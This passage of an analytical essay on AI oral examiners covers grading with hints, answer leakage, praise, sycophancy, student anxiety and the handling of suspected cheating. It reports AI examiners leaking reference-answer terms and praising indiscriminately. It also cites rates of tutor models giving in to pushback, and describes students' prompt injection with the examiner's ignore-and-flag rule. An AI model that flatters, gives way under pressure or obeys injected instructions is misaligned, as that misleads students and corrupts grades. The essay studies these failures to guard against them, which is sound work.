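The total is 18 out of 30. Instructors set the discounts themselves, and Mikhelson gives no evidence that an answer after one hint shows 80% as much understanding as one given without hints.

The discount for hints may also disappear from the final grade. Each topic and level has a maximum number of points, but the examiner keeps asking until the student has accumulated more than that, for example 120%, as a margin against later re-marking. If the maximum is 30, questioning stops at 36. A student who answers every 10-point question unaided has 40 points after four questions. A student who needs one hint per question earns 8 points each time and has 40 after five. Both receive the maximum of 30, so the second student answers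 one more question but loses no marks.

Mikhelson wants students to be able to keep earning points when they succeed with hints. But if a course needs the grade to distinguish independent from assisted work, it should report the number of hints alongside the grade or limit the points available for hinted answers.

### The record of skipped questions

Students could exploit this system by skipping hard questions until an easy one came up. To prevent this, Mikhelson's software keeps a hidden record of the points a student has missed, which he calls the Shadow Ledger. If a student skips a question, or still cannot answer after three hints, the software adds the value of a strong answer to the record. These points count towards the total at which questioning stops, but not towards the grade.

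In the three-question example, the student has earned 18 points and passed up 10. The total of 28 is below 36, so the examiner asks another question. If the student answers it unaided, the total reaches 38 and questioning ends with a score of 28 out of 30. Without the record, the student would have had another question and could have reached 30. Oddly, this student answered two questions unaided and still scored less than the one who needed a hint every time.

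The record can also end a section very early. In Mikhelson's simulated transcript, a student skips an 8-point question and then fails a 10-point one despite three hints. Together they reach the 18-point limit for a section worth 15 marks, so the student scores zero for it after two questions, which is too little evidence for that score. A minimum number of questions per section would give a student who starts badly another chance and still stop others from skipping indefinitely.

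### Keeping the answers away from the interviewer

The discount applies only to hints that the software counts as hints. An examiner with the model answer in its prompt may use a key term from that answer in an ordinary question, and the student can then repeat the term for full credit. Challen and Zilles withheld the rubric and reference answers from the interviewer in the Illinois exam for this reason.

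After each message from the student, a hidden evaluator reads the whole conversation, compares it with the rubric and updates its record of what the student has shown. It then sends a short instruction, such as "ask the student to elaborate", to the interviewer, which writes the messages the student sees. The interviewer receives only that instruction, the transcript, the exam's public description, and the title and general goal of the current part. Its standing instructions are to prefer open questions to ones that break the answer into parts, and to redirect students who ask for help.

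The evaluator can still leak answers through its instructions to the interviewer. In a test with a simulated student who answered only what was asked, the evaluator included terms from the reference answer in its instructions. The interviewer passed these terms on to the student, who received the top grade.

The interviewer can also give away what it learned in training. Any large language model can explain how the Turing test works, even without a reference answer. Challen and Zilles ran their pre-deployment tests on an invented topic so that the simulated students could use only the information they were given. But the interviewer had not learned about that topic in training either, so the tests could not show how much it gives away on a real one.

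Their test software searched the interviewer's messages for phrases from the reference material. The same check could run during real exams and block any message that contains a key term the student has not yet used. It would miss paraphrases, and staff would have to exempt terms needed to ask the question.

### Credit for volunteered knowledge

Under the Illinois rubric, credit also depends on how much the interviewer helps. In its exam on the Turing test, one criterion covers the setup, in which an interrogator communicates by text with a human and a machine. A student who describes this setup unprompted, or after a general question such as "What is the structure of a Turing test?", fully meets the criterion. If the interviewer has to ask "Who participates in the test?", the student only partly meets it. A student who adds nothing to what the interviewer said gets no credit.

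"Who participates?" is a hint, because it tells the student that the answer should mention the participants. It is not a leading question, though, because it does not suggest who they are. The Illinois rule therefore goes further than a ban on leading questions. To apply it, the grader has to read the interviewer's messages as well as the student's and check who introduced each idea.

This was hard. Other graders who re-marked the whole transcripts gave far fewer top grades, largely because they disagreed with the evaluator about what the students had volunteered.

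The rule may also favour talkative students. Someone who gives a short, accurate answer and waits for the next question may know as much as someone who keeps talking. To be fair to both, the course should tell students beforehand that full credit depends on volunteering detail, and the examiner should always try a general follow-up before a specific one. Illinois had to correct a similar problem with its evaluator, which at first ended conversations once students had met most of the criteria. As a result, a capable student who began with a merely satisfactory answer never got the follow-up needed for the top grade.

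### Praise as a clue

Examiners can also give answers away through their reactions. Suppose an examiner says "good" after 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A student who thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and hears no praise, can work out that it is about 88% likely to be wrong and change it. Praising every answer would remove the clue, but it would mislead weak students about how they are doing, and a student who failed could quote the praise in an appeal.

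Language models tend to praise unless told otherwise. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes a viva simulator built to judge whether students had written their own essays. Drake tested it on an essay he had written as an undergraduate. The simulator asked five questions and made an approving remark before each one, including "very clear articulation" (twice) and "very insightful parallel". Church and colleagues acknowledge that it arguably affirms too often. Their prompt asked for probing questions but did not mention feedback.

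The simulator also asked a leading question. It asked how a parable challenged the prosbul, and explained in passing what a prosbul was. Someone who had not written the essay would have learned what its central term meant and that the parable challenged it. This did not matter for Drake, who knew the subject, but it is a serious flaw in a tool for checking authorship.

An examiner can avoid most of this by replying "Thank you" to every answer or going straight to the next question. The software could insert the "Thank you" without using the model, so that it cannot depend on whether the answer was right. The examiner can offer encouragement before the first question and after the last, as the College of Policing advises for witnesses.

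### Agreeing under pressure

Students may also ask for approval directly, or argue when they don't get it. Researchers call a model's tendency to put agreement ahead of accuracy *sycophancy*. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy can reinforce students' mistakes, which harms those who know less and helps those who know more. An examiner that agrees too easily could have the same effect, since a student whose first answer is wrong would build the next one on it.

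*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) measured how often two models from late 2025, acting as tutors, give in to student pushback. In each test, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back. Some students cite their notes or teacher, some plead not to be told they are wrong, and others defend the mistake with irrelevant advanced jargon. The tutor's second reply endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of cases for both models.

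| Type of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Pleading not to be told | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The Illinois exam ran on GPT-5.2, but these rates may not apply to exams, where the instructions are different, or to newer models. The failures were hard to detect automatically. When GPT-5.2 served as a judge, it passed all 322 of its own replies that the final labels marked as giving way. It also passed 200 of Claude's 210 such replies, so it was probably too lenient in general, not just towards its own replies. A course should not rely on the examiner's own model to check whether the examiner has agreed too readily.

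An exam also calls for a different response from the one this benchmark rewards, which is to correct the misconception kindly, as a good tutor would. An examiner who did that while the question was still open would give the student the answer. If a student insists "my notes say I'm right", the examiner can reply, "I've recorded your answer. Would you like to add anything before we move on?" It should say the same to a student whose answer is correct.

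## Student anxiety and distress

A student who keeps asking the examiner for approval may be nervous rather than argumentative. Schürmann, Kärner and Ringeisen (2022), in *Need strength, perceived need support, stress symptomatology, and performance*, list time pressure, little feedback, uncertainty and the need to react quickly to another person as sources of stress in oral exams. An AI examiner removes the other person, but the first deployments show that it can add new pressures.

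### How nerves affect an answer

Stress makes it harder for students to concentrate and to recall what they have learned. Mikhelson cites the theory that anxiety blocks working memory, which students need for holding a question in mind while they compose an answer. A student whose mind goes blank in a written exam can try another question and come back, but in an oral exam the examiner is waiting, and the silence can add to the panic.

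Nerves can also make students hold back things they know, leaving the examiner with only a vaguer answer to mark. *Oral versus written assessments* (Huxham, Campbell and Westwood, 2010) quotes a biology student who was reluctant to say "niche" in a viva despite being 95% sure it was the right word.

Some stress may help, because it makes students prepare and keeps them alert. Hahn, Kropp and colleagues (2017), in *Test anxiety in medical school is unrelated to academic performance*, found no correlation between 48 medical students' anxiety and their marks in a written physiology test. The sample was small, and the students' oral exam was pass/fail, so the study can't show how much anxiety lowers oral exam marks.

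Whether it is unfair for students to lose marks to anxiety depends on what the exam is meant to measure. A trainee barrister has to think clearly while a judge interrupts, so a mock hearing can reasonably reward composure. But a student can understand a computer program without being calm while explaining it. When composure does matter, the exam should reproduce the pressure of the job, because someone who is calm with patients may still be nervous with an AI examiner.

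The NYU exam gave a fifth of its marks for communication, including how well students handled pushback, which is defensible for future product managers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told the grading models to disregard hesitation, but in one exam a model lowered the communication score to 2 out of 4, partly for "severe disfluency and rambling". The student could have been a poor communicator or just frightened. Scoring communication separately at least limits how much nerves can lower the rest of the grade.

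### Oral and written exams compared

Hahn and colleagues measured anxiety half an hour before each exam, using a standard questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The students averaged 50.9 before the written exam and 63.3 before the oral. But the oral always came second, and students learned its exact time only 30 minutes beforehand, so some of the difference may come from the order and the short notice. An AI examiner can avoid the short notice by letting students choose the time, which was the feature NYU students praised most.

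More anxiety does not necessarily mean lower marks. Huxham and colleagues randomly assigned 99 first-year biology students at Edinburgh Napier University to an oral or a written version of the same seven-question test, and let four switch. The test was for practice, and students knew their group four weeks ahead. Of the 91 who took it, the oral group averaged 8.17 out of 14 and the written group 6.24. The oral group also tended to report feeling more nervous, though the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.079).

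The oral group had some advantages besides the format. Interviewers could rephrase a question on request and may have given away answers through their expressions. They also marked the answers themselves, while two people marked the written papers blind. Huxham and colleagues suggest that nerves may even have helped by making students prepare more thoroughly.

In a second test, 24 third-year students answered both written and oral questions about their own fieldwork. They averaged 5.4 in the oral and 4.6 in writing, on a scale from 0 to 6. But everyone did the written part first, and the examiner could follow up on incomplete answers only in the oral. Together, the two tests show that students can do well in a friendly oral despite their nerves, though they might have scored higher if they had been calmer.

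### Whether students get used to orals

Cipra and Müller-Hilke (2019), in *Testing anxiety in undergraduate medical students*, found that anxiety did not fall between the first and third of four oral anatomy exams, held three weeks apart, that 98 first-year students had to pass. On the same 20-to-80 scale, the median score was 53.9 shortly before the first exam and 54 before the third. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, in the students' saliva did not differ significantly between the two exams either. This suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem, since anxiety should then have fallen with repetition.

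Students who failed one of these exams had to resit a week later and then had only two weeks to prepare for the next one, so practice without stakes might work better. Still, the result is some reason to doubt that students will stop being nervous once AI orals become routine. At NYU, all nine survey respondents who had taken an oral exam before found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. The sample is very small, but it provides no evidence that experience helps.

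The examiner's manner may matter more. Schürmann and colleagues studied 92 students in a standardised oral exam at a German university. Students who rated their examiners as meeting their needs for autonomy, competence and personal connection had healthier patterns of stress and emotion. But they gave these ratings after the exam, and those who felt it had gone well may have been more generous.

An AI examiner can adopt only some of this behaviour. It can let students choose the first topic and treat them with courtesy without revealing any answers. Schürmann and colleagues also recommend feedback during the exam, but feedback, like praise, can reveal answers, so the examiner should save it for the end.

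### Surveys of students examined by AI

Three deployments have surveyed their students, with apparently conflicting results.

| | NYU | Northwestern | Bar-Ilan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Spoken | Typed | Typed |
| Help | Simpler questions for students who were lost | Up to three hints, then the answer | No hints; one change of question |
| Stakes | Final exam | Exams in three courses | Three quarters of the grade for an exercise |
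| What the survey measured | Stress compared with a written exam | Stress compared with written exams | Trust in the exam and its value for learning, but not stress |
| Result | 83% found it more stressful in the first cohort, 63% in the second | 52% felt less stress, 21% no change | Ratings rose after the final exercise, but not after a first encounter |

At NYU, 30 students answered the first survey and 32 the second. The share who found the exam *much* more stressful than a written one fell from 40% to 16%, while the share who found it a bit more stressful hardly changed (43% and 47%). Between cohorts, Ipeirotis and Rizakos had changed the voice, used fewer stacked questions, allowed longer silences and added a live transcript. They cannot tell which change helped, or whether the second group of students was simply calmer.

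The share of students who felt comfortable speaking to an AI also rose, from 23% to 44%, and the share who considered it a fair evaluator rose from 33% to 56%. But 53% of the second cohort would still have preferred a written exam, compared with 25% who preferred an AI oral exam and 19% who preferred a human one. Nearly all of those who preferred a written exam had found the AI exam more stressful.

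Among the 98 Northwestern responses, at most about a quarter reported more stress than with written exams. Mikhelson attributes this partly to the absence of an intimidating human examiner, but the NYU exam had no human examiner either, and most of its students were more stressed. Typing may explain the difference, since it lets students revise an answer before sending it. The hints, the ungraded practice mode, or the freedom to leave a topic and return later without penalty may also explain it. The comparison also depends on which written exams the students had in mind, since a calculation-heavy engineering exam may be more frightening than a written exam in product management.

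Before trying either method, Bar-Ilan students expected the course's automatic tests to reflect their understanding better than the AI exam would. Students who first took the AI exam on the first exercise rated it lower afterwards than they had expected to, and those who first took it on the second showed no overall change. Ratings rose only on the third exercise, when almost everyone was taking the AI exam for the second time. Support for keeping AI in the grading also rose, by a net 16% of the 88 students compared.

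Sarne and colleagues take this to suggest that students come to accept this kind of exam on their second encounter with it. Higher grades may also explain the change. Students gave these ratings shortly after receiving a mark, and the median mark was 88 on the third exercise, compared with 80 and 81 on the first two. Only about half of those who sat the third exam completed both surveys, and they had scored better than the rest. The ratings also don't measure stress, since a student can come to trust an exam and still dread it.

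A course could separate these explanations by randomly assigning students to speak or type, with the same questions, help and stakes, and surveying them before releasing grades. Until someone does this, the existing surveys support offering students a typed option, but they do not show that typing itself makes an exam less stressful.

### The professor's voice

For the first NYU cohort, Ipeirotis and Rizakos cloned a course professor's voice from a recording of a conference keynote, expecting a familiar voice to feel more natural. Students described it as "aggressive", "condescending" and "shouting", and one asked them to "make it less mean". A keynote speaker talks fast and projects to a large room, which sounds hostile in a one-to-one conversation. Students also couldn't see a friendly face to soften the effect.

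The second cohort heard a calm, ready-made voice called Alice, and the complaints stopped. The model still had written instructions to play the same professor, "warm but rigorous" with dry humour, so the sound of the voice probably mattered more than the instructions. Reducing the stacked questions may have helped too, because several questions at once seem aggressive in any voice.

A course should therefore try out the AI examiner's voice on students, using real exam questions, before anyone's grade depends on it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also want students to be able to choose the voice and its speed. Jokes are better left out, because a nervous student may not recognise one or may wonder whether the examiner is laughing at the answer.

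### Keeping ordinary nerves manageable

Every student should have an ungraded practice run on the same software, with different questions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos consider this necessary before wider use. Practice lets students learn how the examiner handles silence and how to correct a misheard word before mistakes can lower their marks, though it may not remove the fear of a real exam.

The exam can open with an ungraded question, such as asking the student to describe their project in a sentence or two. Stress tends to peak just before an exam and fall as it goes on, so this leaves the most stressful minutes of the exam ungraded. The graded part can still start with the same topic for everyone.

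Students should be able to pause between questions, which lets them rest without giving them extra time to look up an answer. At Bar-Ilan, the clock stopped before each new question, giving students a break of about 28 seconds. Students should also be able to leave a question and return to it. When a student comes back to a topic, Northwestern's software restores the conversation to where they left it. In a spoken exam, the software would also need to replay the question.

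The examiner's replies to nervous remarks should be the same whether the student is doing well or badly:

| Student | Examiner |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, I'm really nervous." | "Take your time. Tell me when you're ready to go on." |
| "Am I doing okay?" | "I can't comment on your answers during the exam. Would you like to add anything?" |
| "My mind's gone blank." | "You can take a minute, or leave this question and come back to it." |

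"Don't worry, you're doing fine" is kinder, but it has the same drawbacks as praise. NYU made a similar mistake when it instructed the examiner to end the project discussion with "Solid defense", whatever the student had said.

### When a student cannot continue

An examiner also needs a rule for when to stop. Bar-Ilan's rule applied only when a student wrote that they were panicking, crying or unable to continue, or plainly conveyed this. Frustration, tiredness, "I don't know" and complaints about an unfair question did not count. This strictness keeps the software from ending an exam over an ordinary complaint such as "this question is killing me".

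Bar-Ilan's procedure provides most of what a course needs, with some additions:

1. **Stop.** The examiner ends the exam at once, gently, and asks nothing more. For a student who is panicking but might recover, a course could first offer a choice between a break and stopping. Anyone who says they cannot continue should not have to choose. A visible "stop the exam" button would help students who can't find the words.
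2. **Preserve the answers.** The software saves the transcript and marks the session as ended for distress. Bar-Ilan computes no grade, which prevents a half-finished exam from becoming a fail. Staff still have the record if the student later asks what happened.
3. **Reach a human.** The software sends a teaching assistant the student's message and a link to the transcript. An email may sit unread for hours, so the screen should also show a phone number that someone is answering. This matters most for exams taken at home, possibly at night. If a student mentions self-harm, the software should show emergency contacts immediately and alert staff trained to respond.
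4. **Reschedule without penalty.** Bar-Ilan exempts the student from its usual lock on further attempts, so staff can arrange a new session. The new exam should have new questions, and the interrupted one should not count as an attempt.

A student could fake panic to escape hard questions. Students at Bar-Ilan had little reason to do so because staff granted every request for a retake. A course with stricter rules should have a person look into repeated cases rather than have the software judge who is sincere. Occasionally giving a student an undeserved second chance does less harm than making a panicking student continue.

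The examiner should not act as a counsellor. NYU instructed its examiner to direct students to official sources of help, which is sensible because the software can't check on anyone after the call ends.

Sarne and colleagues tested the procedure before the exams began, and it worked. No student triggered it in 546 sittings, but that is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one in 180, so a large course should expect to need it eventually. The system also relied only on typed words, so the count would miss a student who cried without typing anything or who was too anxious to book a slot.

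### Why the examiner should not read emotions

Software could try to catch those silent cases by analysing the student's face or voice. The medical studies give reason to doubt that this would work, because even direct measurements of the body were a poor guide to how individual students felt. Before the written exam in Hahn and colleagues' study, blood pressure rose clearly in 14 students, fell in 11 and hardly changed in 23. In Cipra and Müller-Hilke's study, students' cortisol was modestly correlated with their reported anxiety before the first oral (0.34) but barely before the third (0.07). Women reported more anxiety than men before both exams, yet men had higher cortisol before the third.

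A trembling voice or a frown is even harder to interpret. A student may frown in concentration, or pause because of a stammer. If the examiner asked easier questions whenever it detected fear, students would get different exams because of how they looked or sounded. If it ended the exam instead, it could stop a student who was coping well.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems in workplaces and educational institutions from inferring people's emotions from biometric data, including facial expressions and the sound of a voice. The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret them narrowly, so a university might struggle to justify panic detection as a safety measure. The guidelines do not accept general monitoring of stress as a safety purpose, and they treat a system for detecting burnout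 or depression in education as prohibited.

Bar-Ilan's rule avoids the problem because it responds to what students write. In a spoken exam, the AI examiner can do the same by responding to the transcript when a student says "I can't go on". Some newer voice models process the sound directly and could respond to a shaky voice even if nobody designed them to. The simplest safeguard is to convert speech to text and give the examiner only the text.

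## Suspected cheating

Signs of possible cheating will appear even when an AI examiner works only from text. A student may be unable to explain their own essay, or may type an instruction telling the software to award full marks. These signs suggest different kinds of cheating, which need different evidence, so the software should report exactly what happened instead of only flagging that the student may have cheated.

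| Suspicion | What might raise it | What else could explain it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student did not write the submitted work | Vague answers about decisions in the work | Nerves, forgetting, a teammate's share of the project, AI use that the course allows | Grade the answers; staff look into authorship separately |
| The student is getting help during the exam | A sudden change of style; a second voice | A memorised definition; a flatmate walking past | Record it; staff review the recording |
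| Someone else is taking the exam | A name or face that doesn't match the class list | A changed name; an old photo | A person checks identity, before the exam if possible |
| The student is trying to manipulate the examiner | An answer that contains instructions to the software | A quoted example in a course on AI or security | Ignore the instruction, mark the rest, tell staff |

Identity is the easiest thing to settle in advance. The first NYU cohort said their names and university IDs aloud, and the software checked them against the class list. For the second cohort, Ipeirotis and Rizakos sent each student a personal exam link. But a link doesn't show who is talking, so for an important exam a member of staff should check photo ID.

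### What weak answers show

A student who can't explain a paragraph of their essay either doesn't understand it well or can't explain it under pressure, but they may still have written it. The novice programmers mentioned earlier struggled to explain their own working code, and that was before ChatGPT could have written it for them.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos say the gap between their students' written work and their answers in class was "too consistent to be nerves". That may be true of the class, but it doesn't show whether nerves explain the gap for a particular student.

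Good answers don't prove authorship either, because a student can study a program that AI wrote until they understand it. Bar-Ilan allowed students to use AI, so such a student deserved a good mark there. A course that grades understanding often doesn't need to settle who wrote the work, since that matters only if the rules required students to write it themselves.

### Keeping authorship out of the grade

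At Bar-Ilan, the examiner rates each answer for understanding and, separately, for confidence (high, medium or low) that the student wrote the code. The confidence rating is higher if the student mentions details that only someone who had worked on the code would know, and lower if the student recites theory that would fit any program. A student who defends a bad design choice in convincing detail therefore scores low on understanding but still counts as the likely author.

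The program that reviews the code also rates how machine-made the code's style looks, from 0 to 3. A fixed table combines this rating with the examiner's ratings to classify authorship as "established", "partially established" or "not established". Style alone cannot produce an adverse result. Staff see the result, but it does not count towards the grade.

Sarne and colleagues describe two students whose authorship of their code was judged in an oral exam. One student's code had strong signs of machine generation, with the same pattern repeated across four files. But the student explained it step by step, and the system gave a score of 92 and recorded authorship as established. The other student could not explain a line that ended a loop, asked for a different question, and said they had not written that line. The system gave a score of 69, recorded authorship as not established and referred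 the case to staff. If style had counted towards the grade, the first student would have lost marks for code they understood.

The system recorded authorship as not established in 19 of 461 sittings (about 4%). Staff reviewed these cases and changed no grades. How often the system was right is unknown, because nobody knows who wrote the code.

The style rating was also not fully separated from the oral score, because the same program received the rating, decided authorship and scored the conversation. Oral scores were slightly lower when the code looked more machine-made, which could reflect real differences between students or the rating's influence on the grader. Sarne and colleagues suggest deciding authorship in a separate step, and other courses should do this from the start.

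The viva simulator that Church and colleagues built takes a riskier approach. Its prompt tells the model to rate from 0 to 100 its confidence that the student is the author. In its one demonstration, it gave 95 to Drake, who had written the essay in 2012. But nobody has *calibrated* the score, which would mean checking that about 95 of every 100 students who receive a 95 are the authors. That would take tests on many students who wrote their essays and many who didn't. A single test on a genuine author can't show how often the simulator would give low scores to honest students or high scores to dishonest ones.

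The simulator's written assessment also praised Drake's "excellent command of the subject matter" and concluded that he was the author, but a student can understand a text without having written it. Church and colleagues leave the final judgement to a human examiner. But an examiner may find it hard to ignore a precise-looking number, so the software should show the relevant passages instead of a number.

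### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students have cheated, and that a warning signal flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest students. It flags 40 cheats and about 48 of the 950 honest students, so more than half of the students it flags are innocent.

The share of flagged students who cheated is

share = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the proportion of students who cheat (the *base rate*), *s* the proportion of cheats the signal catches, and *f* the proportion of honest students it wrongly flags. In the example this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0475), or 46%. The table shows how the result changes if the signal still catches 80% of cheats.

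| Cheats per 1,000 students | Honest students wrongly flagged | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flagged students who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 50 | 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 62% |

Instructors rarely know how many of their students cheat, so they cannot tell which row applies. Requiring two signals to agree would reduce false flags, but only if the signals tend to be wrong about different people. A student working in a second language might both give halting answers and write in a simple, predictable style, so both signals could wrongly flag them.

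### Text detectors and second-language writers

Many universities have tried software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The best-known evidence against it is a 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The paper tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

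The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag much less human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested the detector GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to a US master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. The study found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%).

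It would therefore be wrong to quote the 61% figure as if it described today's leading products. But the choice of detector matters a great deal. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, but a detector that flags every manuscript is unusable despite these limitations.

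*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes first deciding what rate of false flags is tolerable, then choosing a detector that stays below it. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

Detectors with few false flags can still miss a lot of AI writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts, but it classed 26.5% to 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. So if a detector doesn't flag a student's work, that is only weak evidence that the student wrote it without AI.

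Even a correct flag may not show that the student broke a rule. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model polish published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged 38% to 80% of the polished ones across both periods studied. The detectors correctly identified AI wording, but the ideas were still the authors' own. Many courses allow this kind of help, and students writing in a second language have the most reason to use it.

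These studies tested essays, abstracts and manuscripts, not exam answers, which are much shorter. Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that the detection company Turnitin suggests a minimum of 300 words. At Bar-Ilan, the median completed third answer was 73 words long. In Chambers and Kelley's test, an old detector flagged slightly more posts by likely-autistic writers than by others (1.9% against 1.5%), and shorter posts more often than longer ones. An AI examiner should not run a detector on students' exam answers. For submitted work, a detector's result can at most prompt someone to look at other evidence.

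### Help during the exam

The transcript may offer clues that a student is getting help. When Challen and Zilles had a language model re-mark the Illinois conversations, it flagged, unprompted, a "marked register shift" between one student's casual messages and polished answers. The student may have pasted in text from a chatbot, or may just have written more carefully when it counted.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos expect follow-up questions to expose a rehearsed script within a turn or two. They point out that a student who has practised enough to answer any follow-up has learned the material, which is not cheating. But they acknowledge that live help from AI may leave no trace in the transcript or the video. Better questions cannot solve this, so the exam has to take place where help is hard to get.

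### Instructions aimed at the examiner

A student may type instructions they hope the software will obey, which engineers call *prompt injection*. Bar-Ilan's examiner ignores the instructions, continues in the same tone and flags the attempt for staff and for the grading program. The flag alone does not change the score. If a student makes threats or hostile demands, the examiner gives a scripted refusal and saves the student's exact words. These procedures worked in tests, and no student triggered them during the course. Challen and Zilles tested their system on simulated students who tried to manipulate it, and all of them received the lowest grade.

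Church and colleagues warn that submitted work can also contain hidden instructions. They recommend accepting it in a secure format, perhaps plain text, and highlighting any attempt to subvert the exam.

The evidence for prompt injection is stronger than for the other kinds of suspected cheating, because the transcript or submission contains the instruction itself. But the student's intention may be innocent. Someone explaining prompt injection in a security exam may well quote an example, so the software should not deduct marks automatically. Staff should also check whether the instruction worked by grading the transcript again without it.

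### What the examiner should do

The examiner should ask everyone the same kinds of probing question, such as why they chose a method or what would happen if the input changed. If only suspected students get the hard questions, they may score lower just because they were suspected. Sarne and colleagues note that institutional guidance is to follow up suspicious work with an oral exam, so an invitation to one can feel like an accusation. Church and colleagues point out that software can examine every student, which removes that stigma.

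The examiner should never accuse a student or bluff. "We know you didn't write this" is false if the only evidence is a vague answer and a style rating. It could also pressure an honest student into agreeing. The witness experiments described earlier showed a similar risk.

The software should record observations and leave the conclusions to people. It should write "In reply to a question about line 40, the student said they had not written it" rather than "The student probably cheated", which doesn't help whoever reviews the case and may prejudice them.

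The examiner should then finish the exam normally and refer the case to staff. Bar-Ilan makes one sensible exception, for students who say that the code on the screen is not theirs. The exam then ends, and staff review the case before the student can start another, because questions about the wrong program would be useless.

There is a good case for confronting a student immediately. An honest student could clear up a misunderstanding while the details are fresh, for example by explaining that a second voice belongs to a flatmate. A student who is getting help might stop, so that the rest of the exam still counts. It can also seem underhand to let someone carry on without telling them they are under suspicion.

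The examiner can deal with most problems without making an accusation. If the transcript picks up a second voice, the examiner can tell any student, "There seems to be someone else talking. Please move somewhere quiet and tell me when you're ready." If it accused flagged students, it would also accuse honest ones, who make up more than half of those flagged in the 1,000-student example. Their later answers would partly measure how well they cope with being accused. Finishing the exam also gives staff more evidence, some of which may clear the student.

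The worry about secrecy is a reason for staff to contact the student promptly afterwards, but it does not justify letting software make the accusation. In a supervised room, an invigilator who sees a phone can act at once.

### A fair procedure afterwards

Before the exam, students need to know what AI use the course allows, what the software records, who can see the recordings, and what happens if they are flagged. Bar-Ilan told students in advance that an AI model would examine them and that cameras would record the room. Staff kept the recordings for a week. Keeping them only briefly protects privacy, but a week is too short for a disputed case, so staff should save the relevant footage as soon as they refer a case.

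The university's rules should also state how sure a panel must be before it finds that a student cheated. Under the *balance of probabilities*, cheating must be more likely than not. A stricter standard makes sense if the student could be expelled. In the main example above, a flag alone doesn't meet even the balance of probabilities, because only 46% of flagged students cheated. If 1% of honest students were wrongly flagged, that share would rise to 81%, which is enough to meet it. But a panel that relied on the flag alone would still punish about ten innocent students, so it needs evidence about the individual.

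Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student disclosed, and the student's own explanation. Programming courses that collect work through a version-control system, as Bar-Ilan's did, may already have a history of changes. A missing history is weak evidence of cheating, because the student may have worked elsewhere and uploaded only the final version.

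The student should receive the transcript and the flagged passages in time to prepare a response, and should be able to submit drafts. A person should then discuss the work with the student again, since someone who froze in front of the software may explain their work well on another day.

Whoever marks the exam should not know about the suspicion. In the study of master's applications, Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the staff would have ranked the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and whether AI had written them. An examiner who suspects cheating could similarly lower a student's grade without making a formal accusation.

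### Supervised rooms

Preventing outside help and impersonation is usually easier than proving them afterwards. Challen and Zilles suggest letting students practise anywhere but supervising exams taken for credit. Their proctored pilot used locked-down university computers. Church and colleagues also want invigilators, who could follow the transcripts during the exam.

Bar-Ilan used a cheaper arrangement, an unattended room with cameras. Students sat at a computer that blocked other programs and websites, and left their belongings in a corner. The instructor watched about five minutes of each hour of footage at double speed, which took around six hours in total, and found no violations. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the instructor did not watch more than 90% of the footage.

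Holding the exam in a supervised room gives students less choice about when and where they take it, though the room need not be large. Bar-Ilan ran all 546 sittings on a single computer, with a three-week booking period for each exercise. Supervising the exam doesn't establish who wrote an essay handed in weeks earlier. If instructors need to know that, they have to collect drafts or have students do some of the writing under supervision.

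## Disability, language and accommodations

Halting answers and long pauses can come from a stammer, a condition that slows a person's thinking, or working in a second language, but they can look like signs of cheating or ignorance. They should lower a student's mark only if the exam is meant to assess speaking fluently under time pressure.

A course may require students to speak without requiring them to be fluent or fast. A nurse handing over a patient has to explain the case aloud, but a stammer does not make the explanation wrong. An air traffic controller also has to speak quickly. A history student defending an essay usually needs only to understand it, and could show that by typing.

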